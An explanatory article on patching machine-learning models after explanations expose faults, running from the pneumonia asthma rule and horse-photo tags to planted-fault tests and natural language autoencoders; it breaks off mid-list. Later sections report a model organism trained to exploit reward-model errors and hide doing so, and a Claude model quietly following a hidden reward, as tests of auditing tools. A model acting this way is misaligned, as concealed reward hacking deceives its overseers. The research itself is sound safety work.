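# Patching machine-learning models after an explanation reveals an error: making repairs predictable and explainable

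## What does it mean to repair a model after an explanation?

Model repair, or patching, means correcting an identified fault in a machine-learning model after training. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. A spam filter, for instance, can learn to tell spam from ordinary mail by training on messages that people have already sorted. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, there is usually no instruction to find and correct when the model goes wrong. The developer may instead have an explanation of why the model gave an output, in terms of its inputs, its internal features or its training examples. Sometimes the explanation reveals that the model relies on a bad reason, even where its outputs are right. The developer then wants to remove the bad reason without damaging anything else, and to know beforehand what the change will do.

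A medical project from the mid-1990s illustrates most of the difficulties of repairing a model after an explanation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes how several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) A less accurate model, made of readable if-then rules, revealed the problem. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

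According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the doctors considered the pattern and said it was probably real. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. The dataset's 46 attributes cover history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the intensive care that followed, so the model associated asthma itself with the lower death rate that the care produced.

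A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home, depriving them of the treatment that had kept their death rate low. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew they could patch a network by retraining it without asthmatics, deleting the asthma attribute, or relabeling every asthmatic as a death. But they decided against using the networks because they could not see what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy is safe. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could correct that by changing one number.

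### One repair, worked through

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to a dataset from the same project, with 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They trained an additive model on 9,847 of these patients, kept the rest for testing, and found the asthma pattern again. An additive model computes a score by adding up separate contributions, one for each attribute:

$$s = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

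Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline and each $f_j$ is a curve that a person can plot. Their version also had ten terms for pairs of attributes, such as age with cancer. The score $s$ is the log-odds of death, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving, and the risk is $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

The following patients and scores are invented. A woman with asthma has a score of -2.0, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%. Her asthma contributes -0.6 to the score. When a developer sets the asthma term to zero, her score rises to -1.4 and her risk to 19.8%.

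Deleting the term also changes other patients' predicted risks. Caruana and colleagues shift each term so that its average over the training patients is zero, which keeps the average score the same when a term is deleted. But if one patient in ten has asthma and gets -0.6, the other nine must each get about +0.067, which they lose when the term is deleted. A man without asthma who also had a score of -2.0 drops to -2.067, and his predicted risk falls from 11.9% to 11.2%. This side effect is small, but it affects 90% of the patients.

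The developer can avoid it by redrawing the curve for asthmatics only, raising their score from -0.6 to the +0.067 that everyone else gets. The average score then rises a little, but the scores of patients without asthma do not change. Either way, the model now treats asthma as irrelevant, which the doctors do not believe. Caruana and colleagues therefore also suggest using expert judgement to give asthma a positive score. The data cannot determine how positive it should be, because they contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care.

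The result is worse if the developer deletes the asthma attribute and refits the model. Many asthmatics wheeze, and wheezing is also an attribute. Suppose the new fit lowers the score for wheezing by 0.4, because wheezing now acts as a proxy for asthma, and leaves the other terms unchanged. If the woman wheezes, her score is -1.8, a risk of 14.2%, and more than half of the correction is lost. If a man wheezes for some other reason, his predicted risk also falls, which the developer did not intend.

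| Change to the model (invented figures) | Wheezing patient with asthma | Wheezing patient without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Asthma term set to zero | 19.8% | 11.2% |
| Asthmatics' score raised to +0.067 | 20.9% | 11.9% |
| Asthmatics' score raised to +0.3 | 25.0% | 11.9% |
| Asthma deleted, model refitted, wheezing takes up -0.4 | 14.2% | 7.8% |

Caruana and colleagues warn more generally that when someone removes an attribute and retrains the model, the curves for correlated attributes change. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) therefore advises developers to keep the offending attribute during training, let the model become as biased as it can, and only then edit the attribute's term. That term then holds bias that would otherwise spread to places where it is harder to recognise.

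### What a repair should achieve

The failure cases in this example are the asthmatics whom the model scored too low. A repair should correct their scores and those of similar patients, such as the asthmatics who arrive next year. It should not harm predictions for other patients. In practice, the developer checks that performance has held up on a benchmark set of cases. The developer should also be able to foresee the repair's effects and explain to a doctor or a regulator what changed and why. The additive model makes both easy. "We set this term to zero" completely describes the edit, and anyone with the table of scores can work out the result for any patient in advance.

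Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, put the first three aims formally. They compare a repair to a medical treatment, which should fix a specific problem and leave the healthy parts as intact as possible. Their statement uses three sets of examples, each example being an input $x$ with its right answer $y$:

- $\mathcal{F}$, the failure cases that users have collected, on which the model predicts wrongly
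- $\mathcal{F}_U$, the failures of the same sort that nobody has observed yet
- $\mathcal{B}$, the benchmark cases

The repaired model $f'$ should satisfy $f'(x)=y$ on $\mathcal{F}$ and, as far as possible, on $\mathcal{F}_U$, while keeping accuracy on $\mathcal{B}$ at or above a set level. A repair method generalises well if it uses only $\mathcal{F}$ but also corrects $\mathcal{F}_U$, and it is efficient if a small $\mathcal{F}$ is enough. Because nobody can test a model on unseen failures, Tanno and colleagues hold back some of the known failures as a stand-in.

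They also divide the failures into types, $\mathcal{F}=\mathcal{F}^{(1)}\sqcup\dots\sqcup\mathcal{F}^{(M)}$, so that a developer can target one type at a time, which they call specificity. Specificity matters when fixing one type makes another worse, as when a test that misses fewer sick patients raises more false alarms. Their own method erases the influence of harmful training examples instead of retraining from scratch, partly because retraining could produce a drastically different model that has lost other good properties of the old one.

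The definition is useful, but it is hard to apply to the asthma case, partly because the hospital records don't contain the right answer $y$. The model predicted that asthmatics would mostly survive, and they did, so the records contain no failure cases of the kind the definition requires. For admission decisions, $y$ should be what would have happened to these patients at home, and collecting that would mean withholding care. The failure set therefore has to come from the doctors' judgement. An ordinary test set is a poor benchmark for the same reason. It comes from the same hospitals, so a model scores better on it by keeping the fault. Whether there is a fault at all depends on how the model is used. Caruana considers the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what patients cost and how they fare under the care they actually get.

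It is also unclear which cases should count as "similar". The 2015 model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, the cause was earlier and more aggressive care. Editing the asthma term repairs the model completely if the fault is that asthma lowers the score, but leaves most of the fault in place if the fault is that the model mistakes the effect of treatment for low risk. An explanation of a single patient's score does not settle which description is right, so the developer has to choose one before asking whether the repair carried over to similar cases.

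The benchmark condition concerns only accuracy. For example, a model might get 900 of 1,000 benchmark cases right both before and after a repair, even though the repair fixed 30 errors and introduced 30 new ones. An error on a case the model got right before a change is called a regression. To catch regressions, a developer has to compare the original and repaired models case by case.

### Why a network has no line to change

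Most current models are neural networks, which have no asthma term and consist of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers $x$ by stored numbers $W$, sums the products, adds further stored numbers $b$, and passes each result through a fixed function $\sigma$: $h=\sigma(Wx+b)$. The stored numbers $W$ and $b$ are the weights (engineers usually call $b$ the biases, but count them as weights). The results $h$ are the activations, which become the next layer's input. Unlike the weights, the activations change from one input to the next.

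Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that already works, usually with a much smaller set of examples. Preference training is a form of fine-tuning for language models, the networks behind chatbots. People or other models mark one of two responses as better, and training makes that response more likely and the other less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for this. A repair can alter weights directly, adjust activations while the model runs, or train the model further.

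The source code of a network describes only the arithmetic, and much the same code could run a pneumonia model or a spam filter. Everything specific to pneumonia is in the weights, thousands or billions of numbers that each affect many outputs. A single unit often has no single meaning. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026, gives the example of a neuron that is active when a patient is 72. It may detect age, numbers above 50, or risk factors in general. Someone who takes it for an age detector and removes it to correct an age bias would also remove legitimate risk assessment. The additive model is built so that $f_{\text{asthma}}$ depends only on asthma, but in a network someone first has to find the part that plays that role, and there may be no single part that does.

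Explanations come in several kinds. An input explanation scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output (feature attribution); for the pneumonia patient, it would give "asthma" a negative score. An internal explanation describes the activations in terms of concepts, for instance that a "respiratory disease" feature was active and lowered the predicted risk. An explanation by training data identifies the past patients who most influenced the prediction, here perhaps a few dozen asthmatics who left intensive care alive. Language models can also give reasons in plain language. These are the easiest to read, but Barez cautions that they are not reliable evidence of what the network computed. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) adds rules that summarise a whole model, such as the one that exposed the asthma problem.

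The kind of explanation a person sees limits the corrections they can give. They can object to an attribute if the explanation scores the inputs, or to a label if it shows training examples.

### From explanatory debugging to expert corrections

The idea of answering a model's explanation with a correction is older than today's neural networks. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) observed that a spam filter lets its user mark a mistake but not explain why it was wrong. They also noted that learned programs have no "source code" that directly represents their logic. They proposed that the program explain how it reached a decision and the user explain where the reasoning went wrong. In a first study, they asked nine students to correct a supposedly automatic labelling of transcripts from an unrelated study of spreadsheet debugging. The students' corrections often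 cited phrases or the relation between passages. Many text classifiers of the time used only single words, so a person may well give a sensible correction that refers to something the model doesn't represent.

In 2015 Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, turned the idea into a set of principles and a working prototype, EluciDebug. Explanations should be truthful and complete without overwhelming the user. The user should be able to act on them directly and to undo any change, and the system should honour every correction and display what it did. EluciDebug sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball, with a classifier that estimates how probable each word is in each folder:

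$$\Pr(w\mid c)=\frac{v_{wc}+n_{wc}}{\sum_x v_{xc}+\sum_x n_{xc}}$$

Here $n_{wc}$ is how often word $w$ occurs in the training messages of folder $c$, and $v_{wc}$ is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. A user who thought "goalie" should count more towards hockey dragged a bar upwards, and the system raised $v_{wc}$. When more training messages arrived, the system rescaled $v_{wc}$ so that the correction would not fade. Even a repair this direct has a side effect, because the extra occurrences enlarge the denominator and so make every other word slightly less probable in that folder.

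Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience, each of whom had 30 minutes to improve the classifier. Forty saw explanations and could correct them, while the other 37 could only label messages. The group that saw explanations reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.85 after labelling an average of 47 messages, against 0.77 and 182 messages for the other group. They also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. But when the researchers recomputed the classifiers offline, using every word in the labelled messages as a possible clue, the label-only group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, because they had supplied almost four times as many labels. Correcting the classifier's reasons therefore achieved more per action than labelling, but did not beat a large set of labelled messages where labels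 were easy to get.

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a 2021 survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, defines the field as fixing or mitigating bugs in a trained model using human feedback on explanations. It defines a bug as any contamination of the learning or prediction process that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors, so the asthma rule qualifies even while it predicts well. The survey describes a loop of showing people explanations, collecting their feedback and updating the model. It found 15 studies that fit this description. Most dealt with sorting texts into categories, and only two used pretrained language models, which were already dominant in NLP, so their findings should be applied to present-day models only with caution. In 2022, Teso and colleagues concluded that no general method yet met all of Kulesza's principles.

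Barez's agenda extends the same exchange to large modern models. In its running example, a general practitioner asks a diagnostic system why it advised against surgery, learns that it gave too much weight to the patient's age, and tells it in ordinary words to stop. A software agent would then find the responsible parts of the network and draw up several candidate repairs. It would estimate whether each repair fixes the problem, whether it generalises and what side effects it has, and show the doctor these forecasts before making a permanent change. The forecasts would come from running each candidate on held-out cases. This is closer to testing a copy of the model than to the arithmetic of the additive model, where one can calculate a repair's effect on a patient nobody has tested.

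The agenda also calls for checks after the repair. One looks for a problem like the wheezing one, testing whether the model relies on date of birth once age has lost its influence. Barez presents all this as a proposal, not a finished system. Some of its open questions would arise with any technique. For example, a doctor who complains that age counts for too much has not specified how much it should count, so Barez would have the agent ask.

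## Does an explanation show what needs repair?

The asthma rule was easy to diagnose because it was a readable part of the model's computation. With a neural network, the developer usually gets the explanation from a separate tool, which can be wrong. If the tool highlights an attribute that made no difference to the output, a developer who trusts it will change something that worked and leave the fault in place.

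Even an accurate explanation can lead to a bad repair, because it may hold for only one input. Suppose a tool correctly attributes one patient's low risk score to asthma, but the network ignores asthma in patients over 80. The first patient's explanation can't reveal this, and a repair that raises every asthmatic's score would make the older patients' scores too high. Other explanations are too vague to act on. "The model relied on the background" could refer to the colour of the sky, a fence or a blurred edge, and each would need a different correction. Even when an explanation gives a precise location, the place where a language model appears to store a fact may not be the best place to edit it.

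### The photographer's tag

Comparing many explanations is one way around the limits of a single one. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this for an image classifier that recognised horses about as well as a deep neural network. For each horse photograph they computed a heat map, a feature attribution drawn over the picture in which brighter spots contributed more to the answer "horse". A program then shrank the heat maps to a common size and sorted similar ones into clusters, so that a person could look at a few typical cases instead of hundreds.

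The clusters corresponded to different ways of recognising a horse. In one cluster, the heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. In another, they highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of riding. In two more, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, they highlighted a small line of text naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text because they came from the same photographer's archive.

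The tag is a spurious feature: it goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Accuracy gave no warning, because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags. To confirm the suspicion, the researchers edited pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it answered "horse". (Removing the tag from pictures does not remove the habit from the model, which takes a separate repair.)

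This discovery was easier because the tag was visible, sat in roughly the same place each time, and appeared in many of the pictures the researchers examined. A person who saw the bright spot could also tell at once that it had nothing to do with horses.

### Tests with planted faults

A success like this doesn't show how often the same tools miss a fault. To measure that, researchers need models with known faults, so they plant the faults themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults at several stages of building an image classifier. In one test, they pasted all the birds in a dataset onto sky and all the dogs onto bamboo forest, so that a model could tell them apart by background alone. In another, they mislabeled some training pictures, and in a third, they replaced trained weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers.

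Feature attributions revealed the background fault but did not reliably expose the wrong labels, because the heat map of a mislabelled dog looked much like that of a correctly labelled one. Some methods produced nearly the same heat maps after the upper layers had become random, so those heat maps could not have depended on what those layers had learned.

Adebayo and colleagues then showed 54 people the predictions and heat maps of sound and faulty dog-breed classifiers, and asked them to judge whether each model was fit to sell. The participants relied mostly on whether the predictions were correct, and failed to identify the faulty models from the heat maps. This is a serious weakness for repair, because a developer needs an explanation most when the outputs still look right, as they did for asthma.

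In the background test, the researchers knew which fault to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), also by Adebayo and colleagues, dealt with faults that the user does not suspect. Using X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, they added a tag, a stripe or a slight blur to the training images of one class. After checking that the resulting models relied on the addition, they tried three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, scores for human-understandable concepts, and rankings of influential training examples.

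A developer who suspects that a model relies on a tag can give it an image with a tag and check whether the heat map highlights it. Someone who suspects nothing has only ordinary images, and must notice that the model's explanations for them differ from those of a sound model. The methods were ineffective under this second condition, especially for the blur, which a heat map cannot single out because the blur covers the whole image. The feature attributions also gave false alarms, highlighting an addition in models that did not rely on it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model is sound.

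### Testing a suspicion by changing the input

To check a suspicion, the developer runs a causal test, changing the suspected feature while keeping everything else as constant as possible and seeing whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag and the car. This is harder with text, because deleting a word can also change the right answer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the procedure for text classifiers. Its main example is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on a large public collection of such pairs.

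The first stage used only the data. The language model GPT-4o read 5,000 training pairs without their labels and proposed 625 superficial patterns, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. After duplicates and faulty code were removed, 172 patterns remained. The procedure then selected ten that were each associated with a particular answer in two separate parts of the data. A simple check of the models' behaviour flagged all ten in both models, because when a pattern was present but its usual answer was wrong, the models gave that answer more often than when the pattern was absent.

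That check can't separate a pattern from whatever tends to accompany it. In the next stage, GPT-4o therefore rewrites each pair so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same. The code checks the first condition, and a different language model checks the second. The measured effect is

$$\Delta p = p(y\mid x') - p(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the original pair, $x'$ the rewritten one, and $y$ the answer that usually goes with the pattern. If a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.80 before the edit and 0.70 after it, $\Delta p$ is -0.10, a fall of 10 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the average fall exceeds 3 points and is statistically significant at the 1% level.

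The targeted pattern pairs an absolute such as "all" in the premise with its opposite, such as "no", in the hypothesis. In one example, the premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the form of a pagoda, and it uses "all" twice for other kinds of temple. The hypothesis is that neither may, because "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o removed both uses of "all" and rewrote the hypothesis so that temples "cannot" take the form because the style is "unknown". The two sentences still contradict each other but no longer contain the pattern.

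The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. The edit removed three other patterns on the list, so a change in the prediction would not show which of the four the model had used. The code also wrongly counts one of those three, a negation word in the hypothesis, as removed, because its word list contains "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot".

| Pattern | Usual answer | Odds ratio in the data | Average fall in BERT (points) | Pairs tested | Confirmed in BERT | Confirmed in RoBERTa |
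|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "All", "every" or "always" in premise, "no", "none" or "never" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | No | No |

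The odds ratio is the odds of the usual answer when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. The causal test confirmed nine of the ten patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa. Both models had learned from the same data, so a developer who looked only at the data, or only at the first behavioural check, would have tried to remove from RoBERTa three patterns that the causal test did not find there.

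The pattern with the highest odds ratio, the one in the temple example, failed the test in both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association in the data. They are right in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for the point. Only 27 pairs were usable, and the average fall in BERT was almost as large as for negation words, which had 421 pairs, so it remains unclear whether BERT uses the pattern.

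The result was more clearly negative for film reviews. On two collections of reviews, the first stage picked out words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which were strongly associated with positive or negative ratings. Thirteen of these patterns occurred often enough to test in BERT, and the test confirmed none. When GPT-4o removed the words but kept the opinion, the probabilities changed by less than one point on average. The researchers then "repaired" one of the models anyway. Retraining its last layer on data balanced for eight of the unconfirmed patterns only lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 91.9%, but erasing the corresponding directions from the activations lowered it to 72.2%. The harm from a wrong diagnosis therefore depends a good deal on how forceful the repair is.

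Where the test did confirm patterns, repairs based on them helped. BERT scored 52.4% on a set of pairs built to catch models that rely on shared words, where guessing gives 50%. Retraining it with less weight on examples that the patterns alone could answer raised the score to 65.0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by at most 1.2 points. For a model that flags toxic comments, comments were grouped by the identity they mention and whether they are toxic, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. The causal test's contribution to that gain is less clear. Including the one pattern that had failed a stricter version of the test gave 70.7%, and the 1.1-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

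Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of a text fixed, so $\Delta p$ measures the effect of the edit and is an upper bound on the effect of the pattern. When a person checked 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the right answer. They also acknowledge that the procedure finds only faults that a line of code can detect in the input, which excludes those that depend on topic or style.

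A causal test also does not show whether a reason is bad. In the toxicity model, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot". Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. The procedure lists this pattern as a spurious feature, alongside mentions of religion and race, but most people would call an insult a fairly good reason to suspect that a comment is toxic. As with asthma, someone who knows the model's purpose has to decide whether the reason is bad.

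### Translating activations into words

All these methods work only if someone already suspects a fault or the fault is visible in the input. Newer tools examine the model's activations instead. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, where each feature ideally has one meaning. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, describes the outputs of such tools as still complex. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have a language model describe the activations in words.

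A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser for text from which the reconstructor can do this well. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

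$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $\hat h$ the reconstruction, and $\bar h$ the average over many texts. A value of 0 means the description was no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

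This measure does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language. They also checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the usable information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

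One of their cases resembles what a developer with a real fault would face. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation the user had mentioned vodka, an apparent trigger, but the descriptions already referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of Russian. The team therefore suspected training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions helped the team form a hypothesis, but the evidence came from replacing the word and examining the training data.

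The reconstructor also lets researchers test causes by changing the activations. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. This produced odd answers more often than a random change of the same kind did. The behaviour was fragile and did not reappear in the public version of the model. In a similar test, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

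Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set up a test with a known answer by using a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. A software agent then had to find the root cause, which was that the model knew of these errors and was exploiting them.

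Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. Typically an agent noticed an odd habit, read the descriptions of the activations, and found the habit labelled as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They contained features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the common cause. A developer who removed the chocolate habit would still have to fix the other 46.

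Natural language autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. Agents that could search all the training data found the root cause more often with the autoencoders. Agents that could search only the first part of the data, which contained the documents about the invented study, gained no advantage because they often found those documents quickly by searching alone. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model named individual habits but not their cause. The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the faulty model, so its own weights contained some information about the invented study, which may have influenced what it wrote about the activations. This is a problem for a developer who plans to edit those activations, though not for an auditor who only wants a lead.

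The best-documented error is that descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading, such as a reference to a particular Korean chronicle when the text is about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes are more often right than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more often true than isolated ones. The rate of false claims did not fall during training. Anyone can check these claims against the text, but there is no such check for a claim about what the model believed or intended. The method also produces about 500 tokens (word fragments) for each point it describes, which makes it impractical to cover every point of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

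By December 2026, Anthropic was relying on tools of this kind, though its interpretability team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had shifted from seeking a complete account of how networks work to research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In Lindsey's view, a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable and is becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production.

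### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Much of the evidence for and against these tools comes from faults that researchers planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method of planting affects the result. They gave small language models, with about a billion weights, one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways. Most add a short extra round of training to a finished model, the usual practice. One mixes the quirk into the preference training the model goes through anyway, which is closer to how a fault might arise by accident. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

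How easily a tool could find the quirk still varied widely. An investigating language model identified it in 41.1% of attempts on average when using an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about a model's activations and is closely related to the natural language autoencoder. Quirks mixed into ordinary preference training were usually among the hardest to find, and were identified in 10.8% of attempts. Szablewski and colleagues also trained fresh models on the outputs of the quirky ones. These showed the quirk about as often as the models they had learned from, but the investigator identified it in only 16.3% of attempts. This may be because the usual extra training uses unnatural texts, which leave an easily detected trace in the activations, separate from the quirk.

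The best results also generally required comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was planted. A developer whose model picked up a fault during its original training often has no such version. Scores on planted faults are therefore likely to be too optimistic for natural ones. The same may be true of the audit of the model that exploited reward errors, because that model learned about the errors from documents written to teach it about them.

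It is hard to tell how over-optimistic these results are. Szablewski and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, their models were tiny by current standards, and the quirks were all still planted. The horse tag and the Russian answers show that explanations can lead people to natural faults. But nobody has a complete list of those models' faults, so we can't work out what share the explanations missed.

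## Can a model be retrained to use the right reasons?

If a developer confirms that a horse classifier relies on the photographer's tag, training it further on the same pictures won't help. "Horse" is already the right answer for every picture with the tag, and ordinary training is based only on answers. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes this problem theoretically in a small network. The valid rule is to answer "yes" if exactly one of two features is present, but a simpler spurious feature also correlates with the answer. During ordinary training the spurious feature competes with the valid rule, and it always ends up dominating if its correlation with the answer is as strong as possible.

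The developer therefore has to supply something that the labels lack, such as a statement of which parts of the input should not matter.

### A penalty on wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, build such statements into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A person marks the irrelevant parts of the training inputs, and the loss gains a penalty for responding to them:

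$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{reasons}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{weights}}$$

$$L_{\text{answers}}=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk},\qquad L_{\text{reasons}}=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2,\qquad L_{\text{weights}}=\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

There are $N$ training examples, each with $D$ parts (such as pixels), and $K$ possible answers. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the right answer for example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to $k$. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked part $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient $g_{nd}=\partial(\log\hat y_{n1}+\dots+\log\hat y_{nK})/\partial x_{nd}$ is how fast the sum of the log-probabilities changes as $x_{nd}$, the value of that part, changes. The $\theta_i$ are the model's weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the last two terms.

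Ross and colleagues penalise wrong reasons instead of rewarding right ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant part should be. They prefer a penalty to deleting the marked parts because people's marks may be imprecise.

An invented example with two features shows the effect. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a horse's outline and -1 for a car's, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the picture has the tag and -1 if not. The score is $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the probability of "horse" is $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. In the training data, every horse has the tag and no car does. One model has weights $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$, and another has $w_1=3$ and $w_2=0$.

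| Picture (invented figures) | Probability of "horse", weights 1 and 2 | Probability of "horse", weights 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag (in training data) | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Car without tag (in training data) | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Horse without tag | 26.9% | 95.3% |
| Car with tag | 73.1% | 4.7% |

Both models fit the training data equally well, with a first loss term of 0.049 per picture. The third term is slightly lower for the first model, which uses the tag, because $1^2+2^2$ is less than $3^2+0^2$. However, the penalty gives the second model the lower total loss. With two possible answers, the gradient with respect to the tag is $(1-2p)w_2$. For a horse with a tag, this is -1.81 in the first model, or 3.28 when squared, and 0 in the second. With $\lambda_1=0.01$, the penalty adds 0.033 per picture to the first model's loss, far more than the third term can offset at the strength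 Ross and colleagues used ($\lambda_2=0.0001$).

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. A network trained with the squares marked as irrelevant matched the 96% test accuracy that the same kind of network reached on digits without squares.

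### Turning a correction into new examples

The gradient penalty needs a model whose gradients one can compute. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, avoid this requirement by translating the user's correction into training examples. Their method, CAIPI, runs in a loop:

1. The program trains a model on a few labelled examples.
2. It picks an unlabelled example, typically one on which the model is unsure, and shows the user the model's prediction with a feature attribution.
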